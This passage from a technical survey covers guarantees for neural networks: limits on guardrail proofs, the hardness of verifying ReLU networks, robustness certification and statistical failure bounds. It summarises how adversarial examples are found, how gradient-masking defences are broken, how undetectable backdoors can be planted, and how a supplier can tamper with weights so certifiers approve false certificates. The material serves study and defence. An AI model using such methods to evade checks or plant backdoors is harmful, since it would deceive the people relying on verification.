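1. Choose a number $n$. For each forbidden prompt $x$, let $T_x$ be the statement "every program that outputs $x$ is longer than $n$ bits".
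2. There are only finitely many programs of $n$ bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. So $T_x$ is true for all but finitely many forbidden prompts.
3. Write a program that searches through the forbidden prompts and all possible proofs, shortest first, and outputs the first $x$ for which the checker accepts a proof of $T_x$. Only the number $n$ itself varies, and writing it down takes about $\log_2 n$ bits. A million, for example, takes 20 bits. For large enough $n$, the whole program is therefore shorter than $n$ bits.
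4. If this program ever output a prompt $x$, then $T_x$ would be false, because a program shorter than $n$ bits would have produced $x$. The checker accepts only true statements, so it can never accept a proof of any $T_x$, even though infinitely many of them are true.

The step from this theorem to the conclusion about guardrails is weak. $T_x$ is about how short a program for $x$ can be, not about whether $x$ is forbidden or whether a filter blocks it. A filter can block $x$ without proving $T_x$. The theorem also holds for a system whose only guardrail is to refuse every prompt, even though no prompt can get past that guardrail. Step 3 even assumes a way to list all the forbidden prompts in order of length. Anyone with such a method could build a perfect filter by listing the forbidden prompts up to the length of a new prompt and checking whether the new prompt is among them.

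Vassilev gives a second version for real models, which accept prompts only up to a maximum length. If short programs can output every forbidden prompt, $T_x$ is false for all those prompts, and Vassilev counts the checker's failure to verify a false statement as a case of the theorem. A maximum length also means that a complete list of forbidden prompts exists in principle, but Vassilev observes that there are too many possible prompts to test them all with the resources on Earth.

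The conclusion may still be true of useful guardrails, which have to let acceptable requests through. Natural language is ambiguous, and in a large public competition that Vassilev cites, attacks on AI agents succeeded almost every time. These facts support the conclusion better than the theorem does.

Even if every model fails on some input, it may fail rarely or often. If a model is wrong on exactly one input $x$, its failure probability is $Op(x)$, the probability of meeting that input in use, which could be one in a trillion or one in two. This is a good reply when errors are accidental, but a weaker one when attackers can look for a failing prompt and use it repeatedly, making a rare input common. Vassilev's practical advice takes account of such attackers. The proof doesn't show how to find these prompts, so NIST recommends that defenders keep searching for them, update the guardrails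 and limit the damage from successful attacks, aiming to make new attacks require more resources than attackers have.

### Why verifying a ReLU network is hard

Computational complexity, or how the work grows with the size of the problem, is a more serious obstacle for fixed networks. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps is at most some fixed power of the input's size. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can confirm a "yes" in polynomial time, given the right evidence. A problem is NP-complete if it is in NP and every other problem in NP can be converted into it in polynomial time. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-complete problem, and whether one exists is the P versus NP question.

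*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) sets out to prove that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. The problem is to decide whether any input in a specified range gives an output in a specified range. If the output range contains the unwanted outputs, "yes" means that the network can fail and "no" means that it has passed. Running the network on a failing input confirms the failure, but nobody knows how to guarantee an equally short proof that no such input exists.

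The proof converts 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem, into a question about a network. A 3-SAT formula consists of clauses such as "$a$ or $b$ or not $c$", and the problem is to decide whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause. Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false. Small pieces of network can then do the logic:

| Logic | Network calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| not $a$ | $1-a$ | swaps 0 and 1 |
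| $a$ or $b$ or $c$ | $1-\max(0,\,1-a-b-c)$ | 1 if at least one input is 1, otherwise 0 |
| all $m$ clauses | sum of the clause values | $m$ only if every clause is true |

For inputs of 0 and 1, the network can output $m$ exactly when some choice of values satisfies the formula. A fast way to verify that the network never outputs $m$ would therefore also solve 3-SAT quickly.

However, networks also accept fractions, which can break the construction. There are eight possible clauses that use $a$, $b$ and $c$, each with or without "not". A formula containing all eight has no solution, because any choice of true and false values violates one of them. But if all three inputs are $\tfrac12$, the terms in each clause add up to 1.5, so every clause gets the value 1 and the network outputs 8.

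Katz and colleagues added a piece of network to keep the inputs close to 0 or 1. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found that it lets through every value in between as well. They repaired the proof by requiring the following expression to equal zero for each input:

$$\max\left(0,\tfrac12-x\right)+\max\left(0,x-\tfrac12\right)-\tfrac12$$

This is zero only when $x$ is 0 or 1. Sälzer and Lange also fixed the argument that the problem is in NP. The original argument used a failing input as the evidence for a "yes" but didn't show that the input could always be written in a polynomial number of digits. They instead use a list of which ReLUs are active. Given that list, linear programming can check in polynomial time whether a failing input exists.

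The repaired theorem applies to very simple networks. The problem remains NP-complete for networks with a single output and one hidden layer (a layer between input and output), and for deeper networks whose weights and biases are limited to zero, one negative value and one positive value. It can be solved in polynomial time if the number of ReLUs has a fixed upper limit, though the time can still grow exponentially with that limit.

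NP-completeness describes the worst case, and a network built from a logic puzzle is hardly typical. The collision-avoidance networks that Katz and colleagues tested have 300 ReLUs each, which allows up to $2^{300}$, or about $2\times10^{90}$, combinations of active and inactive ReLUs. Their software proved that one network always advises "strong right" when an intruder is near and approaching from the left. The proof needed only 58,914 splits on whether a ReLU was active. The software ran out of time on another property.

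*Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) describes a result that worst-case hardness survives random noise in the parameters, unless randomised algorithms can solve every problem in NP in polynomial time. If they cannot, the hard cases are not so contrived that slightly changing the parameters would make them easy.

### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

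Researchers often assumed something stronger than P ≠ NP. The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999, held that for some constant $c>0$, every algorithm for 3-SAT with $n$ variables needs at least $2^{cn}$ steps in the worst case. OpenAI published an AI-generated refutation in October 2026. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) contains another, which an internal Claude model discovered. Both have proofs in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics.

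In Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a blog post, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow gives the new running time. Apart from a polynomial factor, it is

$$2^{O\left(n\,\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n}\right)}$$

The fraction $\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n}$ eventually shrinks towards zero, so the exponent eventually falls below $cn$ for every positive $c$. The fraction shrinks very slowly. With base-2 logarithms, and ignoring the constant hidden in the $O$, the fraction is 0.66 when $n=2^{100}$ and 0.13 when $n=2^{10{,}000}$.

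This removes the support for some claims about verifying networks. One was that any exact verifier must take exponential time in the number of ReLUs on some networks. This followed from ETH because the hard formulas needed only a number of clauses proportional to the number of variables, and Sälzer and Lange's construction turns a formula with $n$ variables and $m$ clauses into a network with $2n+m$ ReLUs. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) concludes that brute-force enumeration is close to the best possible method in terms of the number of inputs. Claims this precise need more than NP-completeness, and ETH was the usual extra assumption.

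The claims might still be true, since refuting an assumption doesn't refute everything derived from it. The new algorithm also doesn't automatically speed up network verification. To use it, one would first have to write the network as a logical formula, which could require far more variables than the network has ReLUs. Fortnow gives a similar reason why the algorithm brings no improvement for the travelling salesman problem.

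The theorem about ReLU networks still holds because NP-completeness never depended on ETH. P versus NP is still open, and Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) advises readers not to expect AI to settle it soon. The refutation changes nothing in practice for now. Szeider (2026), in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's algorithm is just an exhaustive search on any formula with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, which is far more than any computer could store.

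### Flaws that no efficient test can find

Although checking a network is hard in the worst case, the networks people actually use may be easy to check. But someone who trains a model for others could deliberately make it hard to check by planting a backdoor, a hidden flaw that they can trigger at will. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves two theorems about backdoors that no efficient (polynomial-time) test can detect.

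The first assumes that secure digital signatures exist, meaning signatures that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. If they do, a malicious trainer can put a backdoor into any model, and no efficient test can detect it just by giving the model inputs and looking at its outputs.

In the second theorem, the tester can see everything, including the architecture, weights and training data. The theorem covers certain "random features" learning methods, which transform the input with randomly chosen calculations and then fit a model to the results. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, a trainer can plant an undetectable backdoor in such a model by tampering only with the random choices, while following the prescribed training method on the prescribed data.

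The assumptions behind both theorems would fail if P equalled NP, because secure signatures would then be impossible. The refutation of ETH doesn't have this effect, since the new algorithm is still much slower than polynomial time. The theorems do not show that honestly trained models contain such flaws, and the stronger one covers only particular training methods. Both are about detecting backdoors rather than removing them. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) cites later research by Goldwasser and others on removing backdoors without detecting them.

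### The obstacles for a fixed model

Suppose a company buys a ReLU digit classifier and wants to prove that changing each pixel of a particular image by at most two grey levels never changes the answer. Neither Rice's theorem nor Vassilev's argument rules out verifying this, since checking every combination of ReLU states would settle the question. But the problem is NP-complete, so unless P equals NP, no verifier can give an exact answer for every such network in polynomial time. If the company doesn't trust the seller, it also has to consider a planted backdoor, which passing a set of efficient tests would not rule out.

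The company can avoid the worst case by accepting a sound verifier that sometimes returns an inconclusive result. It could also ask for a network that is easier to verify, and *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* suggests special architectures or training methods for this.

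## Guaranteeing that small input changes leave the answer unchanged

The proof the company wants would show that an answer is stable under small input changes, not that it is correct. Researchers who want worst-case guarantees settle for stability because certifying correctness would require knowing the right answer for an input that nobody has labelled. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) write in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on provably stable networks, that "no current paradigm comes close" to certifying correctness. Even stability is hard to achieve, and networks with excellent test scores often lack it.

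### Adversarial examples

Two groups discovered the problem independently in 2013. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) came to it from computer security in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, first published in 2013. They imagined an attacker who wants to get a malicious PDF file past a detector that computes a score and raises an alarm if the score is positive. The attack starts from the malicious file and computes the gradient, which shows how the score responds to a small change in each feature of the file. It takes a small step in the direction that lowers the score fastest, then repeats the process. If a step takes the file further from the original than a set maximum distance, the attack moves it back to that distance. Detectors were easy to evade this way. The attacker doesn't need a copy of the detector, because an attack on a substitute trained on similar data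 can also work on the real detector.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, gave adversarial examples their name. With pixel values scaled to run from 0 to 1, they looked for the smallest change $r$ that makes a network give a chosen wrong answer $l$ to an image $x$ with $m$ pixels:

$$\text{minimise } \|r\|_2\quad\text{subject to}\quad N(x+r)=l,\quad x+r\in[0,1]^m$$

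Finding the exact minimum is hard, so they used an approximate search. It succeeded on every image they tried, in every network they studied.

Their results for MNIST show how different such changes are from ordinary noise. One small network misread only 1.64% of the test images, but adversarial changes averaging 0.058 per pixel (about 15 of the 255 grey levels) made it misread every training image. Random noise of 0.1 per pixel, nearly twice as large, caused no errors. Random noise rarely lands in the small pockets around an image where adversarial examples lie, so a test with noisy images can miss them.

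Some adversarial examples also transfer between networks. When Szegedy and colleagues tested a small network on examples made for a slightly larger one, it misclassified 20.3% of them. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) points out that simple linear classifiers have the same weakness, so depth isn't the cause.

### Measuring the worst case

Any claim about small changes needs a way to measure them, and two distances are common. The maximum distance, written $\ell_\infty$, is the largest change to any pixel. The Euclidean distance, written $\ell_2$, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If every pixel of an MNIST image changes by two grey levels, the maximum distance is $2/255$, or about 0.008, and the Euclidean distance is 0.22. A Euclidean distance of 1 is enough to turn one white pixel black, or to change 1,000 pixels by 8 grey levels each (Cohen, Rosenfeld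 and Kolter, 2019, *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*).

The minimal adversarial perturbation is the smallest change that alters the model's answer. Its size is

$$\Delta(x)=\min\{\|\delta\| : N(x+\delta)\neq N(x)\}$$

Robust accuracy at a distance $\varepsilon$ is then the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly and whose answer survives every change up to that size:

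$$\text{RA}(\varepsilon)=P\big(N(x)=f(x)\ \text{ and }\ \Delta(x)>\varepsilon\big)$$

At $\varepsilon=0$ this is ordinary accuracy. Researchers compute it over a test set, but they rarely know $\Delta(x)$ exactly, so they bound it from above and below.

An attack that finds an adversarial example at distance 0.5 proves that $\Delta(x)$ is at most 0.5. An attack that finds nothing proves nothing. A certificate is a proof that the answer cannot change within some distance $R(x)$, the certified radius, so $\Delta(x)$ is at least $R(x)$. A certifier that can't find a proof hasn't shown that the answer is unstable. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least $\varepsilon$. For any given test set,

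$$\text{certified accuracy}\ \le\ \text{robust accuracy}\ \le\ \text{accuracy under attack}$$

The lower and upper bounds on the share of stable answers can be close. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, trained a network on MNIST and tested how many of its answers, right or wrong, stayed the same when the input moved by a Euclidean distance of up to 0.3. They certified the answers for 95.74% of the 10,000 test images as stable. Several attacks all failed to change the answer on 97.46%. The true share of stable answers lies between these figures, and only 172 images remain undecided.

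### Why surviving attacks is weak evidence

Many researchers have proposed defences against adversarial examples and supported them only with the upper number. This evidence has often proved unreliable, usually because of gradient masking. Most attacks follow the gradient, so a defence can stop them by making the gradient useless, even if all the adversarial examples remain.

Suppose a defence rounds each pixel to one of a few levels before passing the image to the network. Almost any tiny change to a pixel leaves the rounded image the same, so the gradient is zero nearly everywhere, and an attack that relies on it has no direction to follow. But a somewhat larger change still alters the rounded image and can flip the answer.

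In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from a single conference that were claimed to resist an attacker with full access to the network. Seven relied on making gradients useless to the attacker. The researchers broke six of these completely and one partially, keeping perturbations within the limits set by each defence's developers. Against a defence that rounds or cleans up the image, they ran the image through it as usual but computed the gradient as if the defence had left the image unchanged. This gradient is slightly wrong but good enough to guide the search. Against randomised defences, they averaged the gradient over many random draws. Four of the seven defences ended up with 0% accuracy. Adversarial training, which trains a network on adversarial examples, held up better, and one version still had 47% accuracy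 under attack.

Researchers responded by testing their defences with adaptive attacks, which are designed for the particular defence. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) then broke thirteen more defences whose developers had already tested them this way. They concluded that people have to tailor such attacks by hand. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) describes an AI agent that can do this for some defences. The agent broke 18 of 24 textbook-style defences and 9 of 51 taken from real research code. The paper also calls masked and obfuscated gradients the most common reason for false robustness claims.

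Defences that withstand known attacks can still fail because testing with attacks gives only an upper bound on a model's robustness. One successful attack refutes a defence, but a list of failed attacks doesn't prove that no attack can succeed. Attacks are still the quickest way to find out that a model is fragile.

#### The CLEVER score

*Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) tries to estimate robustness without running attacks, starting from a correct formula. A classifier gives each class a score and picks the class with the highest. The margin is the gap between the top score and a rival's. If the margin is $m$ and can shrink by at most $L$ per unit of distance near the image, no change smaller than $m/L$ can bring the margin to zero. For example, a margin of 2 that shrinks by at most 8 per unit stays positive within a radius of 0.25.

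The best value of $L$ is hard to compute for a large network, so the CLEVER score uses an estimate. The method samples points around the image, measures how steeply the margin changes at each, and uses extreme value theory to infer the steepest slope from the largest ones observed. If the estimate of $L$ is too low, the radius will be too large.

Goodfellow (2018) wrote in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound." The counterexample is again a network that rounds its input. Every sampled slope is zero, so the network's CLEVER score indicates extreme robustness, however fragile the network is. Strictly, the formula doesn't apply to a function with jumps, but Goodfellow repaired the example by replacing each jump with a very steep, narrow ramp. For instance, if the ramps fill a millionth of the region around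 an image, 200 batches of 1,024 random samples will miss them all about 81% of the time.

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) replied in *On Extensions of CLEVER* by borrowing Athalye and colleagues' method of ignoring the rounding when computing slopes. With this method, the average score for one large image classifier was 0.102 with rounding and 0.142 without it, so rounding no longer made the network look more robust. This fixes the problem in that counterexample, but only for users who know which part of the network hides the slopes. The score is still a statistical estimate without a proof, and users get no warning when it is wrong.

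### Interval bounds

One way to get a real certificate is to push a whole range of inputs through the network at once. Suppose a tiny network reads a single number $x$, the darkness of one pixel from 0 to 1, and has to choose between 7 and 1. It has two ReLUs, and $m$ is the score for 7 minus the score for 1:

$$h_1=\max(0,\,4x-1),\qquad h_2=\max(0,\,4x-2),\qquad m=1+h_1-h_2$$

At $x=0.5$ the ReLUs give $h_1=1$ and $h_2=0$. The margin is 2, so the network answers 7. To check whether any change of up to 0.1 could alter that, let $x$ range from 0.4 to 0.6:

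1. $4x-1$ lies between 0.6 and 1.4, and so does $h_1$.
2. $4x-2$ lies between $-0.4$ and 0.4, so $h_2$ lies between 0 and 0.4.
3. The margin is therefore at least $1+0.6-0.4=1.2$.

The margin stays positive, so the answer is 7 throughout. This short calculation covers infinitely many values of $x$, which testing could not do.

For a change of up to 0.5, $x$ can be anything from 0 to 1. Then $h_1$ lies between 0 and 3, $h_2$ lies between 0 and 2, and the lower bound on the margin is $1+0-2=-1$. The check is therefore inconclusive, even though no value of $x$ makes this network answer 1. The bound combines $h_1=0$, which requires $x$ to be at most 0.25, with $h_2=2$, which requires $x=1$. Interval bounds allow such combinations because they treat $h_1$ and $h_2$ as independent, although both depend on the same pixel. Here they can certify any radius below 0.25, but no larger radius.

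Branch-and-bound removes the slack by treating each combination of active and inactive ReLUs as a separate case, in which the margin is a simple linear expression:

| ReLU states | Range of $x$ | Margin | Smallest margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| both inactive | 0 to 0.25 | 1 | 1 |
| only $h_1$ active | 0.25 to 0.5 | $4x$ | 1 |
| both active | 0.5 to 1 | 2 | 2 |

The fourth combination, with only $h_2$ active, is impossible. The margin is positive in the other three, so the answer stays the same across the whole range.

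A practical verifier computes a quick bound, splits a case further only where the bound is inconclusive, and drops a case as soon as its bound is positive, so it doesn't need to list all the cases in advance. Researchers call such a verifier complete because it eventually either proves stability or finds a counterexample, even if it has to split every ReLU. Since the problem is NP-complete, this may take impractically long.

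### Randomized smoothing

Interval methods have to analyse the inside of the network. Randomized smoothing treats it as a black box and builds a new classifier around it. The smoothed classifier $G$ returns the class that the original network $N$ most often gives when random noise is added to the image:

$$G(x)=\arg\max_c\,P\big(N(x+\eta)=c\big),\qquad \eta\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

Here $\eta$ is Gaussian noise, drawn independently for each pixel with standard deviation $\sigma$. Let $p_A$ be the probability of the most common answer and $p_B$ that of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues proved that $G$ gives the same answer for every perturbation with a Euclidean length below

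$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations from the mean of a normal distribution. For example, 90% of the distribution lies below the point 1.28 standard deviations above the mean, so $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)=1.28$ and $\Phi^{-1}(0.1)=-1.28$. With noise of 0.5 and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the radius is $0.25\times 2.56$, or about 0.64.

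The proof for two classes considers the worst network that fits the facts. Suppose $N$ answers 7 on 90% of the noisy copies of an image, and an attacker shifts the image by $\delta$. The 90% will fall, and the question is how far. Of all the networks that could have produced the 90%, the one that loses the most has a flat boundary between its answers, at right angles to the shift. That boundary lies 1.28 standard deviations from the original image, and a shift towards it uses up $\|\delta\|/\sigma$ of them. The share of 7s is therefore still at least

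$$\Phi\left(1.28-\frac{\|\delta\|}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ converts standard deviations back into a probability. With $\sigma=0.5$, a shift of 0.3 leaves at least 75% of the votes for 7, and a shift of 0.6 leaves 53%. At 0.64 the share can drop to 50%, and the vote may go the other way. Since a network with such a flat boundary could exist, nobody can certify a larger radius from the two probabilities alone. The argument holds for any network, however complicated.

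In practice, nobody can compute $p_A$ exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimated it by sampling. They classified 100 noisy copies of an image to guess the most common class, then 100,000 more to find a lower limit for $p_A$, using a method with at most a 0.1% chance of a false certificate. If the procedure certifies 10,000 images, as many as ten certificates may be false on average. The certificate therefore covers worst-case perturbations, but the evidence for it is statistical.

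Sampling also caps the radius. Even if all 100,000 copies receive the same answer, the lower limit for $p_A$ is slightly below 1, so the radius can't exceed about 3.8 times $\sigma$, or 1.9 when $\sigma$ is 0.5.

The certificate applies only to $G$, and the original network may be as fragile as before. Using $G$ means running the network on many noisy copies of the input for every answer. Because the program estimates the vote from these samples, it abstains when the vote is too close. An attacker can exploit this by choosing a perturbation just inside the certified radius that leaves the vote almost even. The program will then often abstain, although the exact vote would still favour the right class.

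### The Lipschitz certificate

A certificate can also come from a limit on how much the network magnifies changes. Let $z(x)$ be the list of scores that the network gives to the classes. The network has Lipschitz constant $L$ if

$$\|z(x)-z(x')\|_2\le L\,\|x-x'\|_2\quad\text{for all inputs }x\text{ and }x'$$

If $y$ is the top class, Brau and colleagues' tutorial gives the following certified radius for Euclidean distance:

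$$R(x)=\frac{z_y(x)-\max_{j\neq y}z_j(x)}{\sqrt2\,L}$$

The proof takes three steps:

1. A perturbation $\delta$ moves the list of scores by at most $L\|\delta\|$.
2. The margin shrinks fastest if the top score falls and a rival's score rises by the same amount. When the list moves by a distance $d$, each of the two scores can then change by $d/\sqrt2$, which reduces the margin by $\sqrt2\,d$.
3. The margin therefore shrinks by at most $\sqrt2\,L\|\delta\|$, and it stays positive as long as $\|\delta\|$ is less than $R(x)$.

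If $L=1$ and the two highest scores are 0.9 and 0.2, the radius is $0.7/1.414$, or about 0.49. Once $L$ is known, certifying an answer takes almost no extra computation, because the network has already calculated the scores to produce it.

A good value for $L$ is hard to find. In the two-ReLU network, the scores are $1+h_1$ and $h_2$. When both ReLUs are active, each score rises by 4 per unit of $x$, so $L=\sqrt{4^2+4^2}=5.66$. The margin at $x=0.5$ is 2, so the certified radius is $2/(1.414\times5.66)=0.25$, the same limit as for interval bounds. The certificate allows for the two scores moving in opposite directions, but in this network they rise together, so the true radius has no limit.

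The usual way to find a Lipschitz constant for a deep network is to multiply together the largest factors by which each layer can stretch a change. ReLUs never stretch a change, so only the weights matter. The product is a valid Lipschitz constant but often far larger than necessary, because successive layers rarely stretch the same direction most. Many developers therefore build networks whose layers all have a Lipschitz constant of 1, and train them to have large margins.

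### Certified wrong answers

None of the three methods checks whether the network's original answer is correct. If a network is confidently wrong about an image, a certificate shows only that it gives the same wrong answer for all nearby images. The Lipschitz formula even gives confident mistakes a large radius, because the radius grows with the margin.

Certified accuracy counts an answer only if it is both stable and correct. Tobler and colleagues trained a network on Fashion MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, and certified 83.65% of its answers to the test images as stable within a distance of 0.25. Only 79.54% were both certified and correct. The network's answers to 411 of the 10,000 images (4.11%) had valid certificates but were wrong.

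Those figures also show that a certificate is some evidence of correctness on images like those in the test set. The network was right on 89.1% of the test images overall. About 5% of its certified answers were wrong, compared with roughly 42% of the uncertified ones. But new inputs have no labels, and the certificate for a wrong answer looks exactly like the certificate for a right one. Certified accuracy is measured on a labelled test set, so it can't show whether an individual new output is correct.

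#### Checking against written rules

The objection loses its force where people can write down the right answer. A property for a verifier generally has the form

$$N(x)\in B\quad\text{for every }x\in A$$

For stability, $A$ is a small region around one input and $B$ contains only the network's own answer to that input. Engineers can also choose $A$ and $B$ themselves.

Katz and colleagues did this when they checked the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks with their verifier, Reluplex. Each of the system's 45 networks takes five measurements, including the distance to the intruding aircraft and the speeds of both aircraft, and outputs one of five pieces of advice: a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or "clear of conflict". In the "strong right" rule, $A$ contains every combination of measurements that describes a nearby intruder approaching from the left, and $B$ contains only that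 advice. The proof therefore covers a large region of inputs without needing labelled examples.

The checks also exposed a mistake. Under one rule, if the aircraft were far apart vertically and the previous advice was "weak left", the network had to repeat that advice or report that it was clear of conflict. The verifier found an input for which it did neither, even though a stability check around that input might have passed.

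#### Excessive invariance

A model can be wrong because its answer stays the same. Robust accuracy assumes that a small perturbation never changes the right answer, which Szegedy and colleagues justified for changes too small to see. Certified radii are sometimes large enough to include visible changes. If the true class changes within the certified radius, a model that classified the original image correctly must misclassify some other image within that radius. This failure to respond to a meaningful change is called excessive invariance.

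Researchers have used a distance of 1.58 for MNIST, which allows an attacker to darken ten white pixels by almost half the full range. That may be enough to draw a faint bar across the top of an open 4, so that many people would read it as a 9. A classifier with a certified radius of 1.58 must still answer 4, and certified accuracy counts this as a success.

A classifier cannot be both stable and correct on every image if the allowed changes are large enough. If every pixel may move by half of the full range, any image can become the same uniform grey. A classifier that is stable at that distance on both a 4 and a 9 must therefore give them the same label, which is wrong for at least one of them. A larger radius is a better guarantee only until the correct answer starts to change, and nobody can say exactly where that happens without a specification of what counts as each digit, which is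 missing.

### Certifiers that approve false claims

A certificate can be wrong if the program that issues it is flawed. In a published certifier by Leino and colleagues, which uses Lipschitz constants, Tobler and colleagues found three flaws that an attacker could exploit.

The first was a coding error in calculating the constants. Tobler and colleagues took an MNIST network with no special robustness and repeatedly halved all the weights in one layer while doubling those in the next. The two changes cancel, so the network behaves as before, but the program computed constants that were far too small and therefore radii that were far too large. It reported that 98.42% of the test images were correctly classified and stable at a distance of 1.58. The researchers found adversarial examples within that distance for 8,682 of the images it had certified.

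The program's second error was to certify any answer for which all the classes had equal scores, although a tie is the least stable result possible. An attacker who knows the network can search for an input that produces a tie.

The third flaw came from floating-point arithmetic, the standard way computers store numbers with a limited number of digits. When a network's weights were tiny enough, rounding turned its Lipschitz constants into 0. A constant of 0 means the scores never change, so the program would certify the answer as stable for input changes of any size.

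Tobler and colleagues also found a weakness in the design. Leino and colleagues measured how much a layer can stretch a change with the power method, which approaches the true value from below. An underestimate is unsafe, because it makes the radius too large. Tobler and colleagues used Gram iteration instead, which approaches from above. For a simple layer that doubles one input and leaves another unchanged, the true value is 2:

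| Round | Power method, starting from equal inputs | Gram iteration |
|---|---|---|
| start | 1.581 | 2.236 |
| 1 | 1.955 | 2.031 |
| 2 | 1.997 | 2.001 |

Both columns converge quickly, but only the right-hand one is safe to use at every stage. Tobler and colleagues wrote their certifier in Dafny, a language that checks a program against its specification, and used exact fractions to avoid rounding. On the MNIST network, the share of images it certified was only 0.02 percentage points lower than the unverified program's.

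Even this certifier's proof assumes that the network computes with perfect precision, but real networks round their numbers too. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) looked for certificates that this rounding makes false. For normally trained networks, such certificates exist only at distances between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002, which are far too small to matter. At the usual distances, a search found no false certificate for any test image.

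A malicious supplier can make the problem much worse. Murray added a million to the output of every unit in the MNIST network's last hidden layer, then adjusted the next layer to subtract its effect. In exact arithmetic the two changes almost perfectly cancel. But in the 32-bit format that most networks use, neighbouring numbers near a million are 0.0625 apart, so small differences between scores are lost to rounding. The network's accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and its Lipschitz constants didn't change. The verified certifier approved 9,549 of the test images at a distance of 0.3, but Murray found adversarial examples for 24 of them. Similar tampering produced 204 false certificates on Fashion MNIST and 370 on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. These counts are minimums, since the search could have missed some.

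A larger Lipschitz constant wouldn't fix this. Rounding can move a score by a fixed amount however close two inputs are, so a network that rounds has no Lipschitz constant, as Goodfellow had already observed about CLEVER. Murray instead calculates the most that rounding could change the scores anywhere within the radius, and requires the margin to exceed this as well. The new certifier rejected every certificate that the searches had refuted, and it certified nothing on the tampered networks.

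Allowing for rounding lowered certified accuracy only from 95.40% to 95.17% on the normal MNIST network, but from 35.95% to 16.96% on CIFAR-10. Measuring the rounding in a higher-precision run of the network raised the CIFAR-10 figure to 27.52%. The mathematical theory has a computer-checked proof, but the Python program that applies it is unverified. Most other verifiers don't account for rounding in the network. Murray lists Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, among those that assume exact arithmetic.

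## Bounding the probability of failure in expected use

A certificate for one image covers every change up to a given size, however unlikely, but it does not show how often the classifier will misread the post. Engineers who assess the software in reactors and aircraft have long accepted that a program may sometimes fail, and they try to show that its failure probability is below a stated limit. Bensalem and colleagues, who favour the probabilistic view of safety, want learned components to be assessed in the same way.

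The approach doesn't require access to the model's internals, because the assessor only counts the model's mistakes on a sample from the operational profile. Unlike the PAC bound, the calculation doesn't depend on the model's size. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, add that a reliability claim needs an agreed definition of failure and a description of the conditions of use. They also say that the evidence holds only for the exact configuration the assessor tested.

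### Confidence bounds from a test set

The example digit classifier misread 100 of 10,000 test images. Hoeffding's inequality, a general result about averages, turns this count into a bound. If a model makes $k$ mistakes on $n$ independent inputs, then with confidence $1-\delta$

$$p_{\text{fail}}\ \le\ \frac{k}{n}+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

For 95% confidence, $\delta=0.05$ and the square root is 0.0122, so the failure probability is at most 2.22%, more than twice the observed rate.

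The bound is this loose because Hoeffding's inequality covers any average of quantities between 0 and 1, including ones that vary as much as a coin flip. The number of mistakes varies much less when mistakes are rare, and the exact binomial bound takes advantage of that. If the failure probability is $p$, the chance of seeing $k$ mistakes or fewer is

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}p^i(1-p)^{n-i}$$

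The upper bound is the value of $p$ at which the chance of seeing so few mistakes falls to 5%. For 100 mistakes in 10,000 images, it is 1.18%. A classifier with a higher failure probability would make 100 or fewer mistakes in less than one test in twenty. With Hoeffding's inequality, a test would need about 460,000 images to give a bound this close to the observed 1%.

Both bounds assume that the test images are independent draws from the operational profile and that nobody used them to choose the classifier. Yadav and Bottou's reconstruction of MNIST gives a rough check. Their network's error rate on the released test images was 0.82%, which gives an exact bound of 0.98%. Its error rate on the reconstructed images was slightly above that bound, at 1.08%. This may be chance, since a 95% bound can be too low one time in twenty. But developers had also compared models on the released images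 for two decades, which tends to make error rates measured on those images too low.

### The rule of three

If a model passes every test, the exact bound becomes very simple:

1. A model with failure probability $p$ passes $n$ independent tests with probability $(1-p)^n$.
2. The 95% bound is the $p$ for which $(1-p)^n=0.05$, or $n\ln(1-p)=-3.00$.
3. For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is almost exactly $-p$, so

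$$p_{\text{fail}}\ \le\ \frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call this $3/n$ bound the rule of three. If a classifier labelled 10,000 images without a mistake, its failure probability would be at most 0.03%, with 95% confidence. The bound would rise to $4.7/n$ if the classifier made one mistake, or to $4.6/n$ if it made none but we required 99% confidence.

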